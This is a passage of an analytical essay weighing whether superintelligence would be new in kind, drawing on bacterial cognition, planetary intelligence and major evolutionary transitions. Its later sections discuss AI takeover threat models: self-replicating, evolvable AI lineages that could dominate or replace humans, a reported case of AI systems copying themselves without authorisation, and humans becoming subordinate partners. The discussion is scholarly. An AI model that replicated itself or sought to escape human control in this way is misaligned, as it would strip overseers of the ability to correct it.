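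The rest of the description is less accurate. Slijepcevic takes "Machinocene" to mean that AI will dominate nature by the end of this century. In his essay, Price says only that people will be "sharing the planet" with a lot of non-biological intelligence, and that most specialists expect human-level AI within the century. He doesn't mention the biosphere there either, but a University of Cambridge article about the founding of his centre quotes him on a possible major shift in human history, "perhaps even cosmic history". The claim Slijepcevic attacks therefore fits Price better than Bostrom, who mainly compares superintelligence with other inventions.

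### Four descriptions of one bacterium

Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural Intelligence and Anthropic Reasoning*, bases his argument on four schools of biology that study cognition without starting from brains. The table applies each to a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

| School | Central idea | The bacterium and the sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Relational biology (Robert Rosen) | Every organism contains a model of itself and its surroundings, and acts on what the model predicts | Detecting sugar updates a model that predicts food ahead |
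| Evolutionary epistemology (Donald Campbell, Henry Plotkin) | Living things are knowledge systems, and evolution is a way of gaining knowledge | The bacterium gains knowledge of where the food is |
| Biosemiotics (Thomas Sebeok, Jesper Hoffmeyer) | Wherever there is life, there is also the use of signs | Sugar is a sign that means food to the bacterium |
| Systems view of life (Humberto Maturana, Francisco Varela) | Organisms are self-maintaining networks, and living is a form of knowing | The bacterium settles which stimuli matter to it, and so creates its own world |

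Slijepcevic calls the intelligence that all organisms share "natural intelligence". He thinks they exercise it through "natural learning", which has roughly four steps:

1. Sugar dissolved in lifeless water is only potential information.
2. When a bacterium detects the sugar, the potential information becomes control information, which can guide behaviour.
3. The bacterium changes its own state and what it does.
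4. Its actions change its surroundings, so organisms partly make the environments they learn about.

He first calls this sequence an algorithm, then softens the word, because an automatic procedure would fit badly with his view that organisms act autonomously.

A thermostat seems to go through the same four steps, since its reading switches on a boiler that warms the room. Slijepcevic would exclude it because it isn't alive. But then his account decides what counts as intelligent mostly by whether it is alive, and "all living things are intelligent" comes close to being true by definition.

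The agreement among the four schools also gives him less support than it might seem to. He chose them because they are not biased towards brains, so it is hardly surprising that all four find cognition in things without brains.

He likes to quote the philosopher Karl Popper, who saw little difference between how Einstein and an amoeba search for knowledge. Both proceed by trial and error, but Popper also pointed out that Einstein looks for his own errors and can discard a bad theory, whereas an amoeba that makes a bad enough mistake dies from it.

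*Natural Computational Architectures for Cognitive Info-Communication* (2021) also attributes cognition to every living cell, but it attributes degrees of cognition to artefacts as well. On that view, a superintelligence would be an extreme form of a trait as old as life. Slijepcevic can't accept this, because he follows Rosen in holding that machines can neither be autonomous nor anticipate anything. The claim about anticipation is hard to defend. Rosen says that anticipation requires a predictive model of oneself and one's surroundings, and an electric car that calculates whether its battery will last until the next charger has a crude model of this kind.

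### Memory and anticipation in single cells

Microbes sense their surroundings, whether or not we call that intelligence. A bacterium is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so biologists once wondered how it could tell in which direction the sugar concentration was rising. It might compare the concentrations at its two ends, or compare the present concentration with an earlier one, which would require memory.

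In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that *Salmonella* detect changes in nutrient concentration by comparing the present with the recent past, rather than one end of the cell with the other. They rapidly mixed swimming bacteria into a solution that contained more of an attractive nutrient, at the same strength everywhere. A cell that compared its two ends would have found no difference and carried on as before. Instead, the bacteria stopped tumbling and swam smoothly for a while, as if heading towards food, then returned to normal. When the concentration dropped suddenly, they tumbled more. Biologists later traced the cell's memory of recent concentrations to chemical tags that it adds to its receptors and removes again. In ordinary swimming this memory reaches back only a few seconds.

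Anticipation over a longer time works differently. *E. coli* passing through a mammal's gut usually meets one sugar, lactose, before another, maltose. Amir Mitchell, Yitzhak Pilpel and colleagues reported in 2009 that lactose partly switches on the bacterium's genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on the genes for digesting lactose. This early response helped the bacteria when maltose arrived. They also found that bacteria that had lived for about 500 generations with lactose but no maltose had lost the response.

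Mitchell and his colleagues compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to expect food after a signal and stopped expecting it when the food stopped coming. Each dog learned within its own lifetime, but in the experiment mutation and selection changed the bacterial lineage, and each cell inherited the result without learning anything about maltose. Slijepcevic's idea of natural learning covers both processes, so it hides the difference that matters most for comparing bacteria with machines. A lineage can prepare only for sequences of events that its ancestors met many times.

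Some single cells can do slightly better. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues exposed slime moulds, giant single cells that creep about in search of food, to three spells of cool, dry air at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed down each time. The air then stayed warm and damp, but many of them slowed down again when a fourth spell was due. These individual cells anticipated an event without having any neurons, which supports Slijepcevic's claim that cognition doesn't need a brain, though anticipating a regular event is much simpler than making a plan.

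### The market in genes

Slijepcevic's larger claim is about all bacteria together. In his popular essay, he takes up the microbiologist Sorin Sonea's idea of a planetary "free market" in bacterial genes, in which any lineage that needs a particular gene will find it somewhere on Earth and acquire it.

Bacteria certainly exchange genes. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum took two strains of *E. coli*, each unable to make certain nutrients that the other could make. Neither strain could grow without any of these nutrients, but after Lederberg and Tatum mixed the two, about one cell in ten million could. Each strain had more than one defect, so mutation was a very unlikely explanation. The growing cells must have combined genes from both strains.

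Bacteria also exchange genes across great distances. Chris Smillie, Eric Alm and colleagues (2011) searched 2,235 bacterial genomes for genes that were more than 99% identical in distantly related bacteria, too close a match to have been inherited from a remote common ancestor. They found 10,770 recently transferred genes. Most of the transfers were between bacteria from similar habitats, even when those habitats were far apart, so a bacterium in one person's gut is more likely to share genes with gut bacteria on another continent than with bacteria in the soil outside.

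This supports the idea of a planetary network but not the idea that every lineage gets what it needs. Doctors have treated strep throat with penicillin for about eighty years. The gene for an enzyme that destroys penicillin is common in other bacteria that live on people, and the strep bacterium would benefit enormously from it, but it still hasn't acquired it. Gene exchange therefore isn't a planet-wide search for the genes each lineage needs.

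Slijepcevic also follows the physicist Eshel Ben-Jacob in describing what bacteria do to the carbon and nitrogen cycles as natural computation. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would turn the Earth into a gigantic computer by 2099, and Slijepcevic answers that bacteria did so billions of years ago. But regulation is not enough to show computation. When the climate warms, rock weathers faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet again. This could happen on a lifeless planet, and few people would call it computation. Slijepcevic therefore needs a criterion that counts bacterial cycles as computation but excludes rock weathering, and he doesn't give one. He also relies on Rosen's view that living systems may not be computable, so "computation" here must mean something other than what a computer does.

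### The Great Oxidation Event

His best evidence is what bacteria did to the atmosphere. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Cyanobacteria evolved a way to use sunlight to split water, and released oxygen as waste. For a long time, dissolved iron and volcanic gases used up the oxygen almost as fast as the bacteria made it. Oxygen eventually built up in the air, a change known as the Great Oxidation Event.

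Sulphur in old rocks dates the rise of oxygen. In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light breaks up sulphur gases in a way that leaves an unusual mix of sulphur isotopes in the rocks that form below. Oxygen at about one hundred-thousandth of today's level is enough to erase the pattern. In 2000 James Farquhar and two colleagues reported that the pattern was strong in rocks more than 2.45 billion years old and absent from rocks less than 2.09 billion years old. Simon Poulton and colleagues (2021) followed the change more closely in drill cores from South Africa. They found that oxygen first appeared about 2.43 billion years ago, then came and went several times over around 200 million years before becoming permanent about 2.22 billion years ago.

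Slijepcevic asks how humanity can be said to dominate nature when it depends on oxygen, a waste product of bacteria. He puts a "Bacteriocene" before the Anthropocene, with ages of plants and insects in between, and treats the Machinocene as merely derivative. He wrongly places the oxygenation of the air three billion years before animals and plants; the first animals appeared less than two billion years after it. His main point still holds, because brainless organisms did transform the whole planet, and people have not yet changed the air nearly as much.

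It is much harder to call the event intelligent. Each cyanobacterium split water because this gave it energy, and no bacterium could detect the change in the atmosphere as a whole. The oxygen was probably poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It may also have destroyed the methane that kept the planet warm, which is one explanation for the severe glaciations of the period. Slijepcevic describes bacterial control of the Earth as benign, but in this episode the bacteria seem to have caused unintended harm that they had no way to stop.

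### Bostrom's selection effects, turned on Bostrom

Bostrom became known for *Anthropic Bias* (2002), a book about observation selection effects that begins with the example of a fishing net. If the net's mesh is too wide to hold small fish, someone who catches a hundred fish, all more than six inches long, should not conclude that the pond contains no small ones.

Slijepcevic argues that the human idea of intelligence is a bias of this sort. People have neural intelligence, so they look for more of it and conclude that little intelligence of any other kind exists. He illustrates the bias with two paintings. Leonardo's *Mona Lisa* shows a single individual, whereas Arcimboldo's *Flora* shows a woman made of flowers and leaves. Slijepcevic thinks *Flora* is in some ways the more accurate portrait, because a human body is a community of cells and microbes. He counts about ten microbes for every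 human cell, but Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated in 2016 that the numbers are nearly equal. He adds that Bostrom and the physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced the anthropic principle, paid too little attention to biology, which he considers an anthropic bias in itself.

The complaint may be justified, but the bias is mostly of a different kind from the one Bostrom studies. Biologists can correct a neglect of bacteria by studying bacteria, but nobody can correct in the same way for the fact that every observer's own planet has produced intelligence. Slijepcevic seems to have confused the two. The preprint of his paper, *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (Slijepcevic, 2020), expands Bostrom's "SSA" as the "self-selecting assumption" instead of the "self-sampling assumption".

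The assumption that people are a random sample of observers creates a problem for Slijepcevic, who counts bacteria as observers and puts their number at about 10^30. With eight billion people alive, a randomly chosen observer would have about one chance in 10^20 of being human. Anyone who accepted both the assumption and Slijepcevic's count should be astonished not to be a bacterium. The natural solution is to say that bacteria are not observers in the relevant sense, since no bacterium can wonder what sort of observer it is. Slijepcevic can still call them observers in his own sense, but then Bostrom's reasoning doesn't apply to them.

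Slijepcevic also argues that bacteria are "true observers" by the standards of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which require an observer to detect electromagnetic waves, reflect on what it detects, and communicate across space. Cyanobacteria detect visible light, and he counts photosynthesis, with the oxygen it produced, as their reflection on it. This is a low standard for reflection, since a solar-powered water pump also responds to light and changes its surroundings.

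His argument about communication relies on panspermia, the hypothesis that microbes or viruses travel between worlds. He says nothing prevents viruses from arriving from another galaxy. But at the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, a virus from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about 44 billion years to get here, more than three times the age of the universe. Microbes might survive a trip from Mars inside a rock, but nobody has found one that did. Even if they had, an accidental arrival wouldn't be communication. This is the weakest part of his case, and his argument about cognition in cells doesn't depend on it.

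### Intelligence as a property of a planet

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) give a more careful version of the idea in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates on a planetary scale and is built into how the planet's connected systems work, such as its air, oceans and living things.

Grinspoon is a planetary scientist, and he and his two coauthors wrote mainly for people who look for life on other worlds. They list five properties that an intelligent planet should have. Its intelligence should emerge from the activity of the whole, information should flow through its networks, and that information should mean something to the system. The planet should also adapt as a complex system and maintain itself.

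The condition about meaning provides a test that Slijepcevic lacks. Oxygen levels can change on a lifeless planet, but they are a signal only where organisms detect the change and respond to it. Frank and colleagues point out that bacteria acquire, process, store and act on information, which is how one standard definition describes cognition in animals. *Myxococcus xanthus*, for example, hunts in packs and uses chemicals to lure faster prey. They suggest that such local knowledge might add up to something planetary, and that the ozone layer might act as a kind of membrane. They call these last examples highly speculative. They give no evidence for the step that most needs it, from cells that respond to oxygen to a biosphere that knows about oxygen. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, reports that they call the whole idea a thought experiment.

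They divide a planet's history into four stages:

| Stage | Example | Effect on the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Earth before the Great Oxidation Event | Life has little influence on the planet as a whole |
| Mature biosphere | Earth afterwards | Life and the planet regulate each other, with no intention |
| Immature technosphere | Earth now | Technology changes the planet inadvertently |
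| Mature technosphere | None known | A civilisation changes the planet on purpose, to keep it habitable |

Surprisingly, they rate the present Earth as less intelligent in some respects than the Earth before people, because industry undermines the conditions that it depends on. They express the danger as a ratio:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, P is how much each person emits, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. Suppose a full population would warm the planet by 0.04 degrees a year, the civilisation can tolerate 2 degrees, and B is 1% a year. Then γ is 0.04 / (0.01 × 2), or 2. The civilisation would reach its temperature limit in 50 years, half the 100 years its population takes to grow. When γ is above 1, the model's population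 can crash within a few generations. Frank and colleagues call an earlier version a toy model, but the ratio shows why speed matters. The Great Oxidation Event was a far larger change than global warming, but it took about 800,000 times as long as the industrial age has lasted.

Kelly objects to ranking species on a single ladder of intelligence, and a reviewer of the paper, writing in Inference, extends the objection to whole planets. The reviewer calls such a scale "an unhelpful impoverishment" and asks whether an atmosphere with oxygen is smarter than one without. Like Slijepcevic, the reviewer complains that people tend to rate other species by how closely they resemble humans, but uses the point against planetary intelligence. The reviewer adds that species don't mature and then last for ever, and that astronomers have found no sign of a mature technosphere. The reviewer concludes that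 the proposal is an "adaptive useful fiction", a myth that might help people to look after the Earth.

Even if nobody can rank planets by intelligence, we can still distinguish inadvertent from intentional change, and that distinction favours Bostrom and Price more than Slijepcevic. In an essay for OpenMind, Walker describes an intelligence that can act intentionally on a global scale as something still to come, which would mean that life has not produced one in billions of years.

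### Whether bacteria pass Bostrom's and Price's tests

Bostrom's 2003 requirement that an intellect be integrated would exclude the world's bacteria, which cannot pool what they sense and act on it together. Slijepcevic's better candidate is the honeybee swarm. When a swarm needs a new home, several hundred scouts search for one and advertise what they find by dancing. Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman tested swarms on an island with few natural nest sites, offering them one nest box of ideal size and four that were too small. The swarms chose the best box in four trials out of five, though few scouts had visited more than one box. A swarm then flies to its new home as a unit, so it is hard to say that it lacks integration.

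Swarms and bacteria lack breadth. *Superintelligence 5* compares the ways of being more intelligent to a baker who bakes faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones. Bacteria are like a baker with an enormous output and a fixed set of recipes. Certain bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures, while factories need several hundred degrees and very high pressure to do the same. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in practically every field, and bacteria don't come close. Even if Slijepcevic is right that bacteria are intelligent, a superintelligence would still be the first of its kind.

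Many biologists wouldn't grant him even that much. He admits in his preprint that the concept of natural intelligence is foreign to mainstream biology and lacks properly defined unifying principles. In a similar dispute about plants, 36 plant scientists signed a letter in 2007 against the idea of "plant neurobiology", arguing that plants have nothing like neurons or a brain. One common objection to bacterial minds is that biologists can already explain how a bacterium finds sugar by describing its receptors and motors, so calling this a decision adds nothing. But the same argument would apply to people, and a complete account of a person's neurons wouldn't show that the person never decides anything.

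A stronger objection is that Slijepcevic may have changed the subject. If "intelligence" means any successful adaptation, then intelligence is as old as life, but nobody had denied that adaptation is that old. He could reply that Bostrom doesn't use the word in one fixed sense either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom's 2014 book for using three different conceptions of intelligence and giving little space to defining it. But that vagueness is a reason to set the word aside and compare what bacteria and planners can do, not a reason to think they are alike.

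Price prefers that approach. Bacteria are much harder to dismiss under his test of control over the environment than under Bostrom's definition, because they have changed the planet more than humans have. But they haven't changed course because of a result they foresaw. Cyanobacteria carried on producing oxygen whatever its effect on nearby organisms, and *E. coli* prepares for maltose only because its ancestors often met maltose after lactose.

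People have at least once foreseen a danger that none of their ancestors had faced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, though nobody had yet measured any loss. Researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987. Frank and colleagues count this response as an early example of planetary intelligence.

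Slijepcevic's objection therefore shows that power over a whole planet is old, but not that the planned use of such power is. The only precedent for planned use is human, and it took thirteen years and the agreement of many governments. A superintelligence would be the first non-human planner with that kind of power, and it might not need anyone's agreement.

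## Whether AI is one more major transition in evolution

Some scientists place AI among the major evolutionary transitions, a short list of events that changed the units of evolution or the way information passes from one generation to the next. The first complex cells, the first animals and the first people to use language were also unlike anything before them, so these scientists see AI as both new in kind and part of a series.

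### The list of transitions and its criteria

The list comes from the theoretical biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who published *The Major Transitions in Evolution* in 1995. Their eight transitions are:

1. Replicating molecules came together inside compartments.
2. Separate replicators joined up into chromosomes.
3. DNA took over the storage of information, and proteins took over most of the chemical work. RNA had previously done both.
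4. Simple cells gave rise to complex ones.
5. Asexual clones gave rise to sexual populations.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals gave rise to colonies in which some members never reproduce.
8. Primate societies gave rise to human societies with language.

In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his Antikythera book *What Is Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas summarises three features that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought typical of major transitions. Smaller entities that could once replicate independently can now replicate only as parts of a larger one. They divide the work between them. New ways of storing and passing on information also arise, and these make new forms of selection possible.

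A honeybee colony fits the idea of a major transition well. Its workers specialise and leave nearly all reproduction to the queen, and the colony produces new colonies. Language fits mainly as a new way of passing on information, since people who speak, unlike worker bees, still have children of their own. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, therefore separates transitions that only change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection.

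People have long disputed whether human society is becoming such a unit. *Human societal development* traces the idea of society as an organism to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) describe the questions this idea raises as controversial. Szathmáry, a founder of the theory, is one of the coauthors, so even he treats the last item on the list as partly unsettled.

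### How two microbes became one cell

All animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells. These cells have a nucleus and, with very few exceptions, mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy. In 1967 the biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Biologists now accept this, partly because mitochondria have their own DNA, make proteins with machinery that resembles that of bacteria, and multiply by dividing in two.

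The merger happened perhaps two billion years ago, between a bacterium and an archaeon, a member of another group of simple cells. At first they probably lived close together and used each other's waste products. The bacterium then came to live inside the archaeon, though biologists disagree about whether the archaeon swallowed it or slowly grew around it. Over many generations, most of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved into the host's DNA. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. The cell now makes over a thousand kinds of protein from genes in the nucleus and delivers them to its mitochondria.

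Neither partner can now reproduce without the other, so the merger meets the first criterion. The mitochondria specialise in producing energy, while the nucleus holds nearly all the genetic information. The cell also passes on two sets of genes together, an arrangement that neither ancestor had.

Biologists call a merger of unrelated partners an egalitarian transition, and a union of relatives, such as the cells of an animal's body, a fraternal one. The word "egalitarian" is a little misleading, because the bacterium that became the mitochondrion ended up under the control of the nucleus. Some conflict between the partners also remains. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so a mitochondrial gene can spread by preventing a plant from making pollen if the plant then makes more seeds. In many species, the nucleus has evolved genes that switch pollen production back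 on.

### Agüera y Arcas on people and machines

Agüera y Arcas thinks AI continues this history. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he views intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. When simple entities combine, they can become better at predicting, which helps them survive and makes further mergers more likely.

Agüera y Arcas adds several recent mergers to the 1995 list of major transitions. Farming tied people to crops and livestock, and cities made them depend on one another's specialised work. The Industrial Revolution joined people to heat engines, and he compares this to the arrival of mitochondria because the engines released so much energy. Electrical networks then let people coordinate over long distances, much as the first nerves did for animals. Until the 2020s, all the complex thinking took place in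 human brains. AI adds a great many new predictors, and he calls its emergence "both new and familiar".

He doesn't think superintelligence will be another transition after this one. In his view, AI became general when language models learned to do whatever a user could describe, and further progress is a matter of degree. He also thinks humanity is already superintelligent as a group, since people have built cities together, though few of them could explain how a flush toilet works. On his account, superintelligence might be to present AI roughly what a blue whale is to the first animals, an extreme product of a transition that had already happened.

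AI does worst on the first of the three criteria, which concerns replication. To show how much people depend on machines, Agüera y Arcas imagines a nuclear weapon exploding high above the United States and destroying most of the country's electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. In 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, this would not have been a catastrophe. Today it would stop water pumps, farms and hospitals, and many people would soon die. But people who depend on a power grid for their food can still reproduce without the grid reproducing. AI models never replicated independently, so they could not have lost the ability to do so.

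The division-of-labour criterion is easy to meet. People already leave some tasks to AI and do others themselves, but a farmer and an ox also divide the work of ploughing, and nobody counts them as one new individual.

The best argument for counting AI as a major transition is that it stores and passes on information in a new way, because copying a model's weights copies what it has learned. If a new way of storing and passing on information was enough for language to count as a major transition, it may be enough for AI.

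Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, set a higher standard for a new code. They identify the genetic code and language as the two thresholds that were intrinsically hard to cross. At such a threshold, symbols come to stand for functions, machinery interprets the symbols, and the coded information helps specify that same machinery. DNA meets the last condition because it encodes the enzymes that read it, but a file of model weights contains no instructions for building the chips it runs on.

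Agüera y Arcas also argues that transitions are coming faster, because each one produces better learners. That may be true, but the transitions he adds to the list exaggerate the trend. Farming, cities, steam and electricity all fall within the last twelve thousand years or so, and a biologist who divided the previous billion years as finely might find many more transitions.

So present AI resembles language more than it resembles the complex cell, because it is a new way of transmitting information but has not yet produced a new unit of reproduction.

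### Rainey's test

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks that whether AI is a major transition depends only on reproduction. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he asks when humans and AI together would form a new Darwinian individual, meaning a member of a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Human and AI would have to do these things as a unit, so it would not be enough for people to reproduce while their machines improved.

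He coins the term "autogenic transition" for when a lineage makes a new component itself and later inherits it as part of a larger individual. The complex cell arose differently, because the archaeon did not make the bacterium. Humans make AI, so he looks at what has happened to other things that lineages have made.

Most of them stayed part of the lineage or its surroundings. A duplicated gene gives a cell new abilities without creating a new individual. Beaver dams affect which beavers do well, but beavers have to build and maintain each one, and their young aren't born with dams. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Rainey also discusses peroxisomes, compartments that complex cells assemble from their own proteins and pass on when they divide. Cells now need them, but peroxisomes contain no DNA and have no evolutionary interests of their own. Language is closer to a partner, since children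 inherit it reliably, but it lasts only as long as people speak it.

In rare cases a cancer spreads beyond the animal it began in. Thousands of years ago the cells of one dog's tumour became able to infect other dogs, and their descendants still spread from dog to dog. Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have similar cancers. These tumours are now separate Darwinian lineages, which accumulate mutations and evolve as parasites.

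An escaping lineage can also become a useful part of a larger whole. Some bacteria grow in mats, and mutant cells can exploit a mat by taking its benefits without helping to hold it together. Experiments have shown that under suitable conditions these mutants can leave and found new mats, so cells that threatened the group become its means of reproduction.

### Three routes to a joint individual

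Rainey describes three ways in which people and AI might become linked.

| Route | How AI lasts | Effect on human evolution | New Darwinian individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as lasting infrastructure | Developers retrain and update it, but it has no offspring | Changes which people do well | No, except possibly in a borderline case |
| AI as an evolving partner | AI systems reproduce, vary and evolve | Ties the success of people and AI together | Yes, if the partnership becomes reliable |
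| AI as an inheritance | Children receive AI derived from their parents' AI | Makes parents and their AI succeed or fail together | Yes; Rainey's clearest case |

He puts today's language models on the infrastructure route and describes them as showing "persistence without descent". Developers change them by retraining, and they affect how people learn, work and perhaps choose partners. That can alter selection on humans, but the human–AI pair has no offspring. The borderline case would arise if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People would still do the reproducing, but their fitness would depend on the machine.

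The partnership route resembles the origin of the complex cell because, in both, two separately evolving lineages come to depend on each other. It would also bring the same sort of conflict, since an AI lineage could evolve interests different from its human partners', and the partnership would need ways to punish or exclude cheats. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that human–AI pairs could become a new unit of selection, and warns that the pressures on them might become increasingly opaque to human values.

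A child can inherit the combination of human and AI through a rule alone, without AI entering anyone's genes. In Rainey's example, a society gives each child an AI system derived from those the child's parents used, including what those systems learned.

Rainey illustrates the effect of an outside rule with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in colour. Researchers grew red and green cells together in 60 small wells, where an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they picked 30 of the communities and used each to start two new ones. Green cells grew slightly faster, so when the researchers picked at random, green had taken over after 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest communities, the mixture survived. The cells had no special bond, and the researchers made whole communities reproduce by keeping them apart and choosing which to copy. Rainey calls this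 ecological scaffolding and thinks laws or customs could do the same for people and AI. He expects the partners to become more dependent on each other over time, until the scaffold is no longer needed.

Rainey thinks such transitions could begin soon, but selection on human families would be slow. Suppose children receive a copy of their mother's assistant, much as they inherit her mitochondria. Mothers with one version raise 2.2 children on average, and the others raise 2. If 1% of mothers have the better version at the start, about 10% will have it after 25 generations, or roughly 700 years. AI companies replace their models far more often. If they gave every family the same update each year, a child's assistant would soon resemble its neighbour's as closely as its mother's, and selection would have little inherited variation to act on.

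Businesses might reach that point much sooner. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. Rainey suggests that if a firm's routines, knowledge and decision-making were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and run a very similar firm. Competition would then favour the combinations of firm and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and firms would tend to keep workers who did as the AI directed. Restaurant franchises are a partial precedent, since they copy a manual to new sites and hire staff to follow it. With AI, the copies could be more faithful and could include decisions that franchise manuals leave to managers.

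### Tools that may end up in charge

A transition is harder to notice when the new partner is a product or tool than when it arrives from outside, because people are used to thinking of what they make as theirs. Rainey warns that such a partner may go on looking subordinate while people build it into the systems by which they reproduce and organise themselves.

He also warns that having made AI would not protect people, because nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will control the result. The part of a joint individual best placed to coordinate the whole might not be the biological one, and people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg made a similar argument in 2025, in which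 AI acts "not as a separate agent" but as a core part of a new collective individual.

The comparison with mitochondria applies only if people and AI come to reproduce together. Mitochondria lost their independence because over many generations selection favoured cells that worked well as wholes. People who merely follow a machine's advice may lose a lot of freedom through habit, contracts or law, but they could in principle take it back within a generation.

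A joint individual might also not be a superintelligence. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI composite with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to count as a cognitive individual. An oak tree, for example, is an evolutionary individual, but few people would say it thinks.

### A superintelligence that merges with nobody

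Bostrom usually worries about a machine that makes its own plans, which people may obstruct, rather than one that acts as a partner. Neither version of the theory fits such a machine well, because it would not be a merger of individuals that once reproduced separately, and a single machine that protected itself and upgraded its own design would persist without having descendants. Rainey's infrastructure route is the nearest match, but it assumes that people keep living and reproducing around the machine.

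Agüera y Arcas could reply that no AI is separate from people, because models are trained on what people have written. But an AI can descend from people without being part of them, just as the dog tumour carries the genes of the dog in which it began but isn't part of the dogs it infects.

If a superintelligence made copies of itself that varied and passed on their differences, it would start a new Darwinian lineage. The lineage would also resemble the tumour more than the complex cell, because nothing would have merged into a larger individual. Copies that specialised and could reproduce only as a group might go through a fraternal transition, as the ancestors of animal cells did. At present, though, an operator can run and copy one instance of a model without the others.

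Szathmáry thinks an independent lineage of AI could nevertheless count as a major transition. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Like Boudry and Friederich, they distinguish evolution under human control from evolution in an open environment. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that accompanied the paper, Szathmáry warns of a transition in which evolvable AI would "replace or at least dominate humans".

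In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and colleagues suggest that it may matter more for AI to become complex enough to evolve towards further complexity than to become superintelligent. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of far more intelligent mammals. A transition in AI could therefore come before superintelligence, or without it.

Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, but accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". There is no agreed way to tell when AI's evolution has become uncontrolled. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds, without which regulators can't know when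 to step in.

In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks accepts much of the analysis by Müller and colleagues, but not all their evidence that a transition has begun. They point out that AI systems are growing in scale and complexity, that new training methods reorganise how they process information, and that teams of agents blur what counts as one AI. Brooks replies that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. He thinks a new realm of intelligent life would be a major transition, and so would a human–machine symbiosis that formed a new kind of individual.

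A new realm of intelligent life would fit poorly on the 1995 list of major transitions, because it would not grow out of an earlier step as complex cells grew out of simple ones. The list starts with molecules that could already replicate. The origin of life is a better precedent for an AI lineage that maintained itself on a new material, with a new system of inheritance. That happened only once, as far as anyone knows, so it gives little support to the idea that such events are routine.

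### What earlier transitions left behind

If AI belongs to the series, radical novelty has precedents, so a claim that nothing so new has ever happened is too strong. Bostrom and Price could concede this and lose little, because each transition was itself a difference in kind with its own new features. The nucleus of the complex cell, for example, was new even though chromosomes had come before it.

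A change can have precedents and still be large. Without the complex cell there would be no animals, plants or fungi, and its effects have lasted for perhaps two billion years. A few kinds of complex cell have since lost their mitochondria, but none has become an archaeon again. Agüera y Arcas, who wants to make AI seem less alien, still says that every major transition has been "a big deal".

The history of earlier transitions is more encouraging about the survival of older forms of life. Bacteria did not disappear when complex cells evolved, and asexual organisms and solitary insects are still common. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* explains that major innovations open up new ways of living without closing all the old ones. Some bacteria, for example, came to live in the guts of animals.

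But older forms don't always survive. If organisms that used RNA for both information and chemistry ever existed, as most biologists think, DNA-based life has entirely replaced them. Neanderthals are gone too, along with every other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* first appeared. Bacteria also have an advantage that people lack, since they include an enormous variety of species living in almost every habitat on Earth.

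Much may depend on whether the new forms need the same resources as the older ones. Scientific American's essay raises the hope that machines might mine the outer planets, because they don't need oxygen or food. Szathmáry's institute expects more conflict, because AI and people share resources, and an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. Data centres already use land and electricity that people could use for other things.

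## What novelty would imply about the risk

Humanity has survived every danger of the past 300,000 years, which is some reason to expect it to survive future ones. But this record is evidence only about hazards that existed during that time, so it offers less reassurance about superintelligence if superintelligence is new.

### What 200,000 years of survival shows

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to work out how high the natural risk of extinction could be. Their figure covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and every other natural hazard, including any that nobody has thought of. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving for t years is

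P = e^(−μt)

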